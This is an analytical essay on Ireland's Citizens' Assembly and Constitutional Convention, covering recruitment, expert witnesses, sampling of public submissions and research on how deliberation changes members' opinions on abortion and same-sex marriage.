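The Assembly had trouble keeping its members. In all, 152 people belonged to it, and 20 of the 53 who were replaced had never attended a meeting. Farrell and colleagues (2018) count 76 members at the first working weekend and 73 at the last, in April 2018. Turnout was highest for the abortion vote, at 92. Assemblies in Canada and the Netherlands lost far fewer people, and Farrell and colleagues think an important reason was that Ireland did not pay its members.

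New members joined until the third weekend on abortion, when up to nine people arrived who had missed the first two. Laffoy then left empty seats unfilled until after the abortion vote, because newcomers would have had too much to catch up on. That seems right, though she could have done it one meeting earlier for the same reason. If opponents of abortion dropped out more often than supporters, turnover would have made the skew worse. The official explanation is that most people left because of illness, work or other personal circumstances, which gives no sign that this happened.

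Replacing members led to the one proven breach of the recruitment rules. According to *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*, a single RED C recruiter found seven new members by telephone, through friends and family, in December 2017 and January 2018. All seven attended and voted at the weekend meeting of 13 and 14 January, which was about how referendums are held. The Secretariat discovered the breach afterwards in a random check. Laffoy removed the seven and declared that the majority view on four questions could not be determined. One of those four, on spreading a referendum over several days, had passed with 51%.

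RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that RED C apologised and suspended the recruiter. The Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* covers the demand for a wider investigation. RED C audited its earlier recruitment and found no other cases, but this audit was not independent.

The seven joined eight months after the abortion vote. Taking seven votes away from the winning side would not have reversed any of the abortion ballots either.

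*Representative*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, points out that door-to-door recruitment depends on the integrity of individual recruiters. Ireland has since stopped using it. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page explains that organisers of later assemblies sent written invitations to randomly selected households to improve the geographic spread and the quality of the random selection. Letters prevent recruiters from choosing whom to approach, but they don't control who replies, and a letter is easier to ignore than a person at the door.

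### The politicians at the Convention

*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) describes how the parties chose the Convention's 33 politicians, who were not selected at random. Fine Gael asked for volunteers, and its whip, who manages the party's members in parliament, chose among them. Labour's parliamentary party held a vote. Because the agenda was public, politicians could have put themselves forward to promote a cause.

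To find out whether they did, the researchers combined 19 questions from a 2011 survey of election candidates into one score, with higher numbers being more conservative. The 13 Convention members who had taken part in the survey averaged 4.23, and 69 other elected politicians averaged 5.03. That gap is small compared with the one between the average Fine Gael candidate (8.17) and the average Labour candidate (1.96). The p-value was 0.25, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two groups did not really differ.

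Politicians often sent substitutes, and the gap was wider among the people who actually attended. The p-value for this gap was 0.058, which the paper describes as being 94% sure that the attendees were more liberal. That is a misreading, because a p-value is the chance of getting such a result if there were no difference, and it doesn't directly measure how likely a difference is. The evidence suggests a modest liberal leaning but is too weak to establish one.

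On same-sex marriage, all six politicians who answered the survey before the discussion were in favour, and so were 76% of the 45 citizens who answered. The politicians therefore can't have created the majority. The final vote supports this, because even if all 33 politicians were among the 79 members who voted yes, so were 46 of the 66 citizens, or about 70%. The 79% is therefore a little less misleading than it first appears, though the citizens had spent the weekend in discussion with the politicians before voting.

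### Choosing members by their opinions

The Irish experience is not unique. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* (2024) compares the stated politics of participants in a climate assembly in Herefordshire, England, with those of the county as a whole. The assembly had significantly fewer Conservatives than expected from a random draw. The data come from a follow-up survey, so some of the shortfall could be due to who answered it.

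An obvious remedy is to ask people their opinion during recruitment and set quotas for the answers. The organisers of the 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit did this by asking potential members how they had voted in the referendum on leaving the European Union. REF's *Impact case study database*, part of the UK's assessment of university research, describes it as the first UK-wide citizens' assembly. Climate Assembly UK later asked people about their attitudes to climate change. Ireland did nothing similar, which Farrell and colleagues think was arguably a shortcoming that future assemblies could correct.

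Setting quotas by opinion would have been harder for abortion than for Brexit. The Brexit organisers had an official result from the year before, which gave them the exact proportion of voters on each side. An Irish organiser in 2016 would have needed a poll, and in the 2017 poll 39% of people either didn't know how they would vote or wouldn't say. If this group had been given its own quota, recruiters would have had to go door to door looking for people who wouldn't give an opinion.

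The choice of question would also matter. A quota based on repeal would group a person who wanted abortion allowed only after rape with one who wanted it available to everyone, even though they would disagree about most of Ballot 4B. Whoever wrote the question would have some control over who got in. People who knew how the quotas worked could also lie about their views to get a place.

Even if people answered honestly and every quota were filled, the opponents of abortion in an assembly might not be typical of opponents in general. Those who agree to spend five weekends discussing the subject may be milder, or more open to persuasion, than those who refuse. Members chosen as opponents might also feel that they had been sent to represent a side and be slower to change their minds.

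Another approach is to include every serious viewpoint rather than try to match proportions. Farrell and colleagues attribute a version of this to the political theorist John Dryzek. It would suit a body whose only job was to find the best arguments on each side. But the Assembly decided its recommendations by majority vote, so the number of people on each side also mattered.

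## How expert witnesses are chosen and what influence they have

Laffoy chose the witnesses, and the Assembly's members had only a limited say. She told the Oireachtas committee that the Expert Advisory Group, made up of three lawyers and two obstetricians, had an "integral role" in planning the programme and finding speakers, and that the Secretariat had also helped. Under the Assembly's rules, the steering group of members could make recommendations on oral presentations.

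Members had more influence over which subjects were covered than over who spoke. After the first weekend they told the organisers what they wanted to learn about, and the later programme followed their requests quite closely, with foetal abnormalities in January and then rape and abortion law abroad in February. But they did not pick the doctor or lawyer who covered each subject. For the advocacy groups, each member named three from each side on a form printed with the Citizens' Assembly's *Revised List of Advocacy Groups, Interest Groups, other Representative Organisations* (2017). According to the form, the Chair would make the final decision so that she could keep the sides in balance.

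This was a sensible way to divide the work, but a programme built on members' requests will reflect who the members are. If only about one in ten wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment, as the February survey suggests, most requests must have come from people who were undecided or wanted change. They may not have thought to ask what the amendment's supporters believed it had achieved.

### Factual briefings and opposed ethicists

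Laffoy's rule was impartial experts on law and medicine and opposed speakers on the ethics of abortion. The Citizens' Assembly's summary of the programme names 25 experts and 17 advocacy groups. Sorted by profession and by known position, they divide like this:

| Speakers | Number | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 8 | Facts about the law |
| Doctors | 9 | Facts about medical practice |
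| Other factual speakers | 4 | Crisis pregnancy services, support after rape, abortion worldwide, and an introduction to ethical reasoning |
| Ethicists on abortion | 4 | Arguments, two speakers on each side |
| Advocacy groups | 17 | Arguments: eight groups against abortion, eight for repeal, and the Church of Ireland's General Synod, which fits neither camp neatly |

Watt and Farsides spoke on the moral status of the foetus in January. Joan McCarthy, for the pro-choice side, and Dónal O'Mathúna, for the pro-life side, spoke on reproductive autonomy in February. The organisers had planned both sessions for the same afternoon, but one of the speakers had to postpone. The members therefore had a month to think about the foetus before they heard the arguments about the woman, and nobody can now tell whether the delay mattered.

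Facts and arguments are also harder to separate than the programme suggested. Adrienne Foran, a specialist in the care of newborns, described what happens when a woman continues her pregnancy after a diagnosis of foetal abnormality. Patricia Lohr described how British clinics treat women who end their pregnancies. Both talks could be entirely accurate and still leave members with quite different ideas of the law's purpose.

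### The complaints about balance

Most of the complaints were about the factual speakers. In its paper to the Assembly, Family & Life wrote that Lohr and the Guttmacher Institute's Gilda Sedgh had addressed the members "under the guise of independent experts", and that nobody had told the members that Lohr's employer, the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, was Britain's largest abortion business. The group thought the organisers had already settled on an outcome and were guiding members towards it.

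The Irish Catholic's *Citizens' Assembly on abortion looks increasingly like a foregone conclusion* quotes a similar complaint from Sinéad Slattery, spokeswoman for the Pro Life Campaign. She said that the British service had campaigned publicly against Ireland's constitutional protection for the unborn. She wanted a neutral institute to present the international figures, which Sedgh had been due to cover.

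The campaign also objected that members would not hear from people who believed the amendment had been good for Irish society. In The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens' Assembly not balanced*, Cora Sherlock called this a "glaring omission" and asked for a full weekend on their views, with testimony from parents of children with Down syndrome. Slattery wrote in The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly putting the Eighth Amendment on trial* that the programme also moved too fast. She thought the members were taking their job seriously but had to leave each point just as they began to understand it.

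In The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair defends presence of abortion advocates*, Laffoy replied that leaving out material the members had asked for would have been a "serious omission". According to RTÉ, she had looked for experts who had not taken a position on the amendment. Where a speaker had ties to an organisation that people associated with one side, she had asked for a factual account, and The Journal quotes her as saying that she explicitly told these speakers not to act as advocates.

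That description was more candid than the one she gave parliament in September, when she called the factual speakers "neutral expert witnesses" and said that members "were not burdened" with having to consider whether personal views lay behind the information. But considering that is part of reviewing a case. A speaker who sticks to the facts still decides which ones to include, and members who believe the speaker is neutral have less reason to ask what is missing.

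The published list partly supports the complaint. Laffoy balanced the ethicists exactly and the advocacy groups almost exactly. But of the 21 factual speakers, two worked for organisations that campaigners placed on the pro-choice side, and none had a comparable connection to the other side. Her own rule would have allowed her to ask an anti-abortion organisation that supports parents after a difficult diagnosis for a factual account of its work, on the same terms as Lohr.

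Sherlock also had a point about the missing subject, since none of the listed sessions covered the benefits that supporters attributed to the amendment. One submission that members received claimed that 100,000 people were alive because of it. A demographer with no position on abortion could have examined that factual claim, but the programme left such claims to the advocates. The recordings that members heard of six women came closer to covering the subject than critics allowed, since Laffoy told the committee that the women's pregnancies had ended in different ways. However, each woman felt that the amendment had affected her decision.

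Sedgh and Lohr cannot have created the majority for change, because most members already wanted change when they answered the February survey, on the morning of the day the two spoke. Any influence they had would more likely have been on how far members wanted to go, which is what surprised people about the Assembly.

Campaigners on the other side also complained. Abortion Rights Campaign, which called itself the largest pro-choice organisation in Ireland, protested in its *Open Letter to the Citizens' Assembly* (2017) that Laffoy had not invited it. After the advocates had spoken, it issued a press release, *Unchallenged Claims Made By Anti-Choice Advocacy Groups at Citizens' Assembly*, objecting that the format let false statements stand. One of its examples was a claim by Maria Steen of the Iona Institute, a Catholic advocacy group, that repeal meant killing infants for profit.

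Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the programme was balanced, because campaigners have reason to complain whatever it looks like. The objection about unchallenged claims deserves attention whichever side makes it. Members had plenty of time to question the advocates, but they could only challenge a false statement if they already suspected it was false.

### How 13,000 submissions became 300

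Members of the public could write to the Assembly until 16 December 2016. The Citizens' Assembly's *Submissions on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* reports about 13,075 submissions, 8,092 through the website and 4,983 by post. The Secretariat published about 12,200 of them. Of the 872 it left out, 517 were anonymous or had an unreadable signature and 325 were accidental duplicates. It rejected only four as offensive and eight as irrelevant, so there is little sign that anyone filtered submissions by viewpoint at this stage. The website may have lost some others in the final week's rush.

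The 99 members had jobs and could not be expected to read every submission. With help from the Central Statistics Office, the Secretariat numbered the submissions and drew 300 at random, without sorting them first. The sample had 185 online submissions and 115 postal ones, almost exactly the proportions in the whole collection. Members received the 300 before the February weekend and discussed them at their tables. In a note at the front of the Citizens' Assembly's *Random Sample of Submissions Received on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*, they were asked to read everything if they could, and otherwise to dip in and out.

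The sample represented the submissions fairly, but the mix of submissions depends as much on how well campaigns mobilise as on any other factor. Under its rules, the Assembly counted a letter with twenty signatures as one submission, but counted the same letter sent separately by twenty people as twenty. Two of the first dozen submissions in the sample make the same argument about a human being's stage of development, environment and dependency, in nearly the same words. Another reads, in full, "repeal the 8th".

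A random sample is also likely to miss unusual arguments. If *k* of the 13,075 submissions make an argument, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is about (1 − 300/13,075)^*k*. This is about 10% for an argument that 100 people made, 79% for one that ten people made, and 98% for one that a single person made. Such omissions would be fine in a survey of opinion, but in a moral inquiry the members may most need to hear an argument that only one person thought of.

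The organisers partly made up for this. At the members' request, they prioritised publishing personal stories and submissions from advocacy groups and other organisations, and listed the two separately. At the March meeting Finegan, the Assembly's secretary, showed members how to search the rest. A determined member could therefore have looked for an unfamiliar argument, though it is hard to search for one you haven't thought of.

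The Secretariat could instead have sorted the submissions by argument and given members the best statement of each. That would have been far more useful, but an official would have had to decide which arguments were distinct and which versions were best. Random selection avoided those decisions, which was attractive because campaigners were already accusing the organisers of bias. The Citizens' Assembly has since removed the full collection from its website, so outsiders can no longer check how many arguments were missing from the random sample of 300.

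### How closely members' questions followed the experts

The complaints assume that witnesses have influence. Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023), in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, tried to measure that influence using the Assembly's public recordings. They took YouTube's automatic captions for 64 presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening speeches. The captions contained more than 380,000 words and covered abortion, ageing, climate change and referendums. "Expert" is a loose term here, because the presenters included advocacy groups and people with first-hand experience as well as academics.

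They analysed the text with topic models, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. For abortion they chose ten topics, including human rights and travel abroad for an abortion. They then tested whether a topic that took up more of a presentation also took up more of the question sessions soon after.

When an expert spoke almost entirely on one topic, the model predicted that about half of a later session would be on that topic (95% confidence interval 40% to 70%). Opening speeches and procedural business did not have this effect. The result held when the researchers left out each of the four subjects in turn and when they split the texts into blocks of 500 words. For each topic, they had used the later session that discussed it most, which raises the estimate, but averaging across the sessions led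 to the same conclusion.

Part of this relationship comes from the way the organisers designed the day. They scheduled the question sessions so that members could question the people who had just spoken, and members could be expected to ask about those speakers' subjects. The transcripts also include the experts' answers. If a member asked one short question about rape and a specialist replied for two minutes, the reply counted towards the topic's share of the session. The figure of one half therefore reflects both the members' interest and the length of the experts' answers.

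More importantly, the study measures what members talked about, not whether they agreed with the witnesses. If an advocate argued for ten minutes that life begins at conception, and members then spent half an hour explaining why they don't believe it, the topic model would record this as strong influence. Müller and colleagues provide good evidence that whoever chooses the witnesses can greatly influence what members discuss, but they can't show that members reached the conclusions the witnesses wanted.

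The most important discussions may have been the ones at the tables, which were not recorded. The researchers used the question sessions as a stand-in for these discussions because each table had drawn up its questions beforehand. To check this approach, they read four sessions by hand and found that 63 of the experts' 69 answers addressed the question directly. This suggests that the experts usually answered what they were asked, but it doesn't show how well a table's public question represented its private conversation.

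The study also compared different kinds of speaker. For each presentation, the researchers took the main topic's share of a later question session and subtracted its share of the presentation. Women scored 0.22 lower than men, more than half a standard deviation, and a second analysis also found that members reacted less to female experts. Academics scored 0.24 lower than other speakers, but this result is inconclusive because the second analysis found only a small difference that could easily have been chance.

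The gender difference is worrying, though it is based on 23 presentations by women, only six of them by academics. It could reflect prejudice or the topics the women spoke about, since members may be slower to ask questions in public after, say, a talk on the care of rape victims. The paper's recommendation to invite more practitioners because academics attracted less discussion seems premature. One of its two analyses found no clear difference, and a witness who leaves members with few questions may have explained the subject well.

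### Changing the order of the experts

Leino, Kulha and colleagues (2022), in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, tested whether witnesses change what people conclude by varying the order in which participants heard them. In March 2021, they ran an online mini-public in Finland on the government's COVID-19 restrictions. Seventy people completed it, in two groups of 35. One group questioned a lawyer and a social scientist on the Saturday and two health experts on the Sunday. The other group questioned the same people in the reverse order.

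The researchers expected health experts to make people more favourable to restrictions, and legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected the experts a group heard first to have the more lasting effect. The lawyer and the social scientist stressed basic rights and inequality, while the health experts worried more about people who ignored the rules. Participants adjusted their questions to these concerns.

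Support for five restrictions, on a combined scale from 0 to 50, changed as follows.

| | Legal and social experts first | Health experts first |
|---|---|---|
| Support at recruitment | 37.45 | 35.03 |
| Change by the end of Saturday | +2.40 | +1.74 |
| Change from Saturday to Sunday | +0.34 | +0.66 |
| Total change | +2.74 | +2.40 |

Both groups moved in the same direction by about the same amount. Some of this shift was probably a response to the news, since infections were rising and a separate survey of people outside the event also found more support for restrictions than the recruitment survey had. Leino and colleagues concluded that neither the experts' field nor the order had a systematic effect.

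With 35 people in each group, however, the experiment could only have detected a fairly large effect. The standard errors of the two total changes are 0.89 and 1.32 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.89² + 1.32²), or about 1.6 points. For the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 4.5 points here. The average participant moved only 2.6 points over the whole event, so the order of the experts could have had a larger effect than that and still have had a good chance of going undetected.

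The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +3.5 points, so a large order effect is unlikely. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of two or three points on a scale of 50, which could decide a close vote such as the Assembly's second ballot.

Answers to one question did change after the experts spoke. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the government should rely on clear orders instead of recommendations. In the group that heard the health experts first, agreement rose by 0.46 points on the Saturday, then fell by 0.63 on the Sunday, after the legal and social experts. Agreement hardly changed in the group that heard the experts in the opposite order. The researchers ran a dozen such day-by-day comparisons, so this result could be partly due to chance. If the effect is real, it counts against the idea that the first experts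 permanently shape how participants see the issue, but it raises the worry that people may be swayed by whoever spoke last.

The Finnish organisers also gave their experts much less control than the Irish ones did. There were no lectures or briefing papers. Small groups wrote the questions, and the experts had about two minutes for each answer, with no chance to prepare. Leino and colleagues think this may be why they found that the experts had so little influence. If so, the result supports question-led hearings, but it is less reassuring about a body like the Assembly, where experts wrote papers and presented them before taking questions. The Finnish participants were also unusually well educated, with 64% in the highest education category compared with 23% of the population.

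### Repetition, and a review of 92 studies

According to Müller and colleagues' summary, Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020) found that members in the Irish Assembly's later sessions on climate change were more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it. This is closer to a measure of influence on conclusions than anything in the transcripts study. But experts repeat good ideas, and members might have recommended the same ideas after hearing them once.

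Repetition matters when planning a witness list. If four speakers share a view, members have some reason to take it more seriously if each speaker reached it independently, but not if all four learned it from the same source. Members will find it hard to tell which is the case unless someone asks the witnesses where they got the view.

The broadest overview is *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* by the political scientist Jens Newig, which reviews 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics. Newig finds substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussions and the recommendations. He does not treat this as a fault in itself, which seems right, because there would be little point in inviting experts who had no influence. In his view, whether the influence is undue depends on how the organisers design the process and on the political setting.

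Newig describes several ways experts can influence members. Experts can frame the subject or set the agenda, members may defer to their authority or know much less than they do, and facilitators can pass an expert's view along at the tables. He finds these effects stronger when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose experts secretly or from too narrow a range. In assemblies with more time, competing experts and neutral facilitators, participants consistently showed they could reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgement.

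These conclusions fit the Irish and Finnish findings well, but they mostly describe which features tend to occur together. An organiser who allows more time may also recruit better facilitators and have more money, so the review can't show how much each feature contributes. Causal evidence was thin when Leino and colleagues designed their experiment. They knew of no earlier study that had systematically examined how expert hearings shape opinion in a mini-public.

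### A jury that rejected its sponsor's case

In a well-known case from 2016, a citizens' jury in South Australia declined to follow the advice of official experts. In May, a state royal commission had recommended pursuing a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste. The commission forecast that income would exceed costs by more than 100 billion Australian dollars over the life of the project. The government then asked the jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea. The jury had more than 300 members, far more than usual, and met for six days in October and November.

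The organisers picked the opening witnesses. Jurors could then choose others from a list of people who had contributed to the public inquiry, so critics of the plan could testify without a government invitation.

In their final report, two thirds of the jurors opposed the plan under any circumstances, and the rest would have continued with it on conditions. The majority thought the economic forecast rested on unsupported assumptions, did not trust the government to manage such a project, and objected that Aboriginal elders had already said no. The last objection was moral, so although an economist could have improved the forecast, no expert could have told the jurors how much the elders' refusal should count.

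The case shows that a jury can reject its sponsor's proposal even when the sponsor has paid for both the jury and the expert case for the proposal. It is much less clear how much the choice of witnesses contributed to that result. Many jurors may already have distrusted the government or disliked nuclear waste, and some may have deferred to sceptical experts just as others might have deferred to the commission. The case is also famous partly because the jury said no. An assembly that examined its sponsor's proposal just as carefully and agreed with it would attract much less attention, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had simply done as it was told.

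### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Hearing witnesses who disagree with each other is the best-supported approach. Newig's review points to competing experts, and the swing in the Finnish group suggests why, since a second pair of experts could undo the effect of the first. Ireland used opposed witnesses on the moral status of the foetus. It could have done more on the factual subjects without pairing every doctor with another doctor. Telling members who employed each speaker, and what that employer had campaigned for, would have answered much of Family & Life's complaint with almost no extra work. Newig also stresses openness about how organisers select experts and present evidence in a second review, *Scientific Expertise in Citizen Assemblies*.

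Pairing opposing experts and giving them equal time can make a settled factual question look open. This is less of a problem for moral questions, where the disagreement is usually real, but two speakers may still leave out a third position.

There is less evidence for letting members choose witnesses, and it comes mainly from the South Australian jury and the Finnish experiment, in which participants chose the questions but not the experts. Letting members choose can also be difficult to arrange. For three Scottish juries on wind farms, a supervising board chose the candidates, and the organisers still had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses. Members may also prefer speakers they already agree with, so a skewed membership could produce a skewed witness list.

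The Irish assembly tried to prevent this with a form that asked every member to name three groups from each side. But that gave the pro-choice majority most of the say over who would speak for the pro-life minority, and people are not always good at picking the most persuasive version of a view they reject. It might work better if pro-choice, pro-life and undecided members each chose some of the speakers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would require members to reveal their opinions early, which could make those opinions harder to change.

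Newig's review found that more time helps, and the Finnish results are at least consistent with that. Both groups rated the experts' answers as more useful and more profound on the second day, whichever experts they heard. They may have learned to ask better questions, or people may just give more generous ratings at the end of an event. Laffoy added a fifth weekend to the abortion programme, but it was used for the ballots, and members heard no new witnesses. The most useful extra session would probably have been one after the advocates spoke, with some of the factual speakers brought back to check the advocates' claims. A member who doubted that the amendment had saved 100,000 lives, or that repeal would mean killing for profit, could then have asked someone outside the two campaigns.

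## How discussion changed members' opinions

Between February and April 2017, the share of Assembly members who wanted a different constitutional position on abortion rose from 62% to 86%. Members did change their minds, mostly during the weekends they spent together, but the cause is much less certain because they read papers, heard witnesses, talked at their tables and learned what everyone else thought within the same few days. Nobody surveyed a similar group that did only some of these things. Studies with comparison groups, including a smaller Irish study from 2011, provide some of the missing evidence.

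### Net and gross change

An assembly's final vote can hide how many members changed their minds. *Net change* is the shift in the group's average or majority, so opposite shifts by individual members can cancel out. *Gross change* counts everyone whose opinion moved in either direction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In favour before | 12 | 12 |
| Moved from against to in favour | 2 | 7 |
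| Moved from in favour to against | 0 | 5 |
| In favour after | 14 | 14 |
| Net change | +2 | +2 |
| Gross change | 2 | 12 |

Both groups would announce that support had risen from 60% to 70%, but almost everyone in Group A kept their view, while more than half of Group B switched sides. The people in Group B may have listened carefully to each other, or many of them may have had no settled view and would have answered differently on another day.

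Researchers asked the Convention's members about same-sex marriage at the start of the weekend and again towards the end, and 51 members answered both times. The counts here are calculated from percentages reported by Farrell and colleagues. Two of the 40 members who began in favour moved against, and seven of the 11 who began opposed moved in favour. In total, nine members changed sides, and support rose from 40 to 45. All 11 initial opponents were ordinary citizens.

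The numbers are very small, so seven out of 11 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of the nine switchers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would still occur about 18% of the time. The people who answered were also more supportive of same-sex marriage than the Convention as a whole, which backed it by 79 votes to 19.

Across the seven topics in Farrell and colleagues' table, 22 of 73 opponents of a change (30%) came round to it, and 16 of 261 supporters (6%) turned against it. Farrell and colleagues read this as clear evidence that significant numbers of opponents changed their minds, but the percentages can mislead because the two groups differ so much in size. If a few people on each side waver or tick the wrong box, the smaller side will tend to show a higher rate of change. Without same-sex marriage, the counts are 15 and 14. More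 opponents moved on same-sex marriage than on any other topic, but 11 people are too few to show how persuasive the weekend was.

### Six surveys on abortion

The Assembly's members answered the same question on abortion six times, at the start and end of each of the last three weekends. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest support for change. They leave out blank answers and come from the counts that Farrell and colleagues published.

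| Survey | For change | Neither | Against change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Saturday | 55 | 25 | 8 | 3.85 |
| February, Sunday | 63 | 12 | 9 | 4.10 |
| March, Saturday | 69 | 8 | 5 | 4.23 |
| March, Sunday | 66 | 13 | 3 | 4.33 |
| April, Saturday | 70 | 8 | 10 | 4.18 |
| April, Sunday | 75 | 4 | 5 | 4.44 |

Farrell and colleagues call the overall movement marginal, which seems too modest for a rise of more than half a point on a five-point scale. Some of the rise could come from different people answering each survey, so they also tested the 74 members who answered both the first and the last. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people by how far they moved and compares the ranks of those who moved in each direction. The p-value was 0.026, meaning that a shift at least this lopsided would occur about one time in 40 if members had been equally likely to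 move either way.

The published counts also show that at least ten of these 74 members came to support change between February and April. At most 55 of them can have supported it in February. In April, 75 of the 84 members who answered the question supported it, and only ten of those 84 were outside the group of 74, so at least 65 of the 74 must have been in favour by then. The article does not report how many members moved in each direction, so the total number who moved could be a good deal larger.

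Most of the movement came from members who had been undecided. A statistical model of 83 members' repeated answers suggests that those who began in the middle moved about 0.4 points towards change per weekend, while those who leaned mildly either way moved about 0.3. These rates assume that the model counts time in weekends, as its coefficients imply. Members who strongly opposed change hardly moved. The article describes the conservative minority as also moving in a liberal direction, but this was clearly true only of its milder members. The February survey found only two mild opponents and six strong ones.

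The researchers also found that members without a university degree changed their answers more, by about 0.13 points (p = 0.042). This result is less certain than the p-value makes it look, because the model used several times as many observations as the Assembly had members and so must have counted the same people repeatedly. The researchers found no significant relationships in a separate model that also included traits such as age and sex. Members who said they knew less about the subject did not change more than the others.

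### Could something else explain the rise?

The Assembly had no control group to help rule out the influence of outside events, so the best available evidence is the timing of the changes in members' opinions. In the table, the average rose by a total of 0.60 points between the Saturdays and Sundays and did not rise over the two gaps between weekends. On the more general question of whether the constitution should change, which members answered from the first weekend, the average rose during all five weekends and fell in three of the four gaps. If news or campaigning had been the main cause, members' opinions should have changed at least as much during the weeks at home. Later national polls also gave results similar to the one from early 2017, so a nationwide shift in opinion is an unlikely explanation.

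Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern in who moved. Survey answers are partly random, so people who give an unusual answer once will tend to give a more typical one the next time. In a group that leans towards change, this alone would make the undecided appear to move towards change and the firmest supporters appear to soften. It can't easily explain the rise in the average, because random errors in different directions roughly cancel out across the group.

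The missing baseline is harder to correct for. By the time the organisers allowed a question on abortion, members had already heard the talks on the moral status of the foetus. Answers to the general question suggest only a small rise over that period, but that question probably would not have detected any members who became more cautious about abortion because of the talks.

The researchers had ties to the process they were studying. The Irish Research Council and the Assembly's own Secretariat jointly funded the work, and three of the four authors, Farrell, Suiter and Harris, had earlier supported the Convention. Secretariat staff handed out and collected the survey forms. None of this suggests that anyone altered the results, and the same article openly reports the shortage of conservative members and how the organisers limited the questions, sometimes down to the wording. But members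 who thought the process was biased had to give that opinion to the people running it.

### Studies with comparison groups

We the Citizens, the 2011 pilot that helped bring about the Convention, tried to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compares 100 people who attended a weekend assembly with 101 who received some of the same briefing material at home, and with a larger group who only answered the surveys. It covers tax and public spending, on which Ireland then faced painful choices.

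Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% among those who attended. It fell from 53% to 49% among those who only received the papers and from 50% to 46% among those who received nothing. Support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85% among those who attended and did not change among those who only received the papers. O'Malley and colleagues saw this as strong evidence that discussion, rather than information, causes the changes seen in such events.

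That claim goes further than the design allows. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The readers had said they could not attend the weekend, and the attendees were more interested in politics from the start. The researchers also had to assume that the readers had read what they received. Besides talking to each other, the attendees heard the experts in person and could ask them about points of fact. The journal version, *Does talking matter?*, claims only that there is evidence of a separate effect of deliberation.

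The attendees' gross change (how far each person's opinion moved, regardless of direction) was significantly larger than the readers' on only two of the eight questions, state assets and student fees. The two experts agreed with each other on both. On the other six, the readers may have changed almost as much as the attendees, but in different directions, so their changes partly cancelled out. Discussion may therefore have done more to align people's changes of opinion than to cause them. A group's members might move in the same direction because they had found the better argument, or because they had noticed which way others were moving.

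America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, provides a larger sample. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five subjects, while a control group of 844 only answered the surveys. The average positions of Republican and Democratic participants moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. The control group's views hardly changed.

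Participants moved to the left on immigration but to the right on the economy. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), their average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 on immigration and rose from 4.26 to 4.79 on the economy. This suggests that organised discussion doesn't push people to the left on every subject. It may still do so on moral questions such as abortion, which was not one of the five subjects discussed.

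Most of the change did not last. By July 2020 the immigration average had climbed back to 4.01 and the economic one had fallen to 4.34, and the long-term effect on policy views, measured against the control group, appears to have disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is supposed to capture what people think when the arguments are fresh, so later fading does not undermine it. This is reasonable for a spending decision due next month, but less convincing for a moral judgement, because people who had seen a good reason to change their view might be expected to remember it.

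The control group in Dallas did not receive the briefing material, so the event can't show whether reading or talking changed participants' opinions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the two and found little or no change among people who only received information.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, is useful mainly for its data on people who did not take part in discussion. It analyses two online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta in 2022 and 2023. Both polls randomly assigned people to discussion or a control group, but the analysis covers only those who completed both surveys. The 2022 poll alone had more than 6,000 people in each group.

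Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. Kendall's tau (τ) compares how participants rank by support for a proposal before and after discussion. It is the number of pairs of participants that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the number of all pairs. It equals 1 if no pair swaps, even if the whole group's support has risen or fallen. The share of pairs that swap is (1 − τ)/2.

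In 2022 the median tau was 0.248 among people who took part in discussions and 0.296 in the control group, so about 38% of pairs swapped order after discussion and about 35% swapped without it. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%. The difference was small, but it appeared on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Most of the reshuffling also occurred in the control group, whose members answered the same questions twice without taking part in discussions.

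People with extreme opinions in both groups also tended to give milder answers the second time. Goyal and colleagues measured this with a correlation of 0.591 for participants and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. Without a control group, an organiser would have credited almost all of this softening to discussion. These were online surveys on technology policy, and people's answers on abortion are surely more stable. Still, the results are a good reason to give little weight to the seven Convention members who changed their minds.

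### Information, reasons and group pressure

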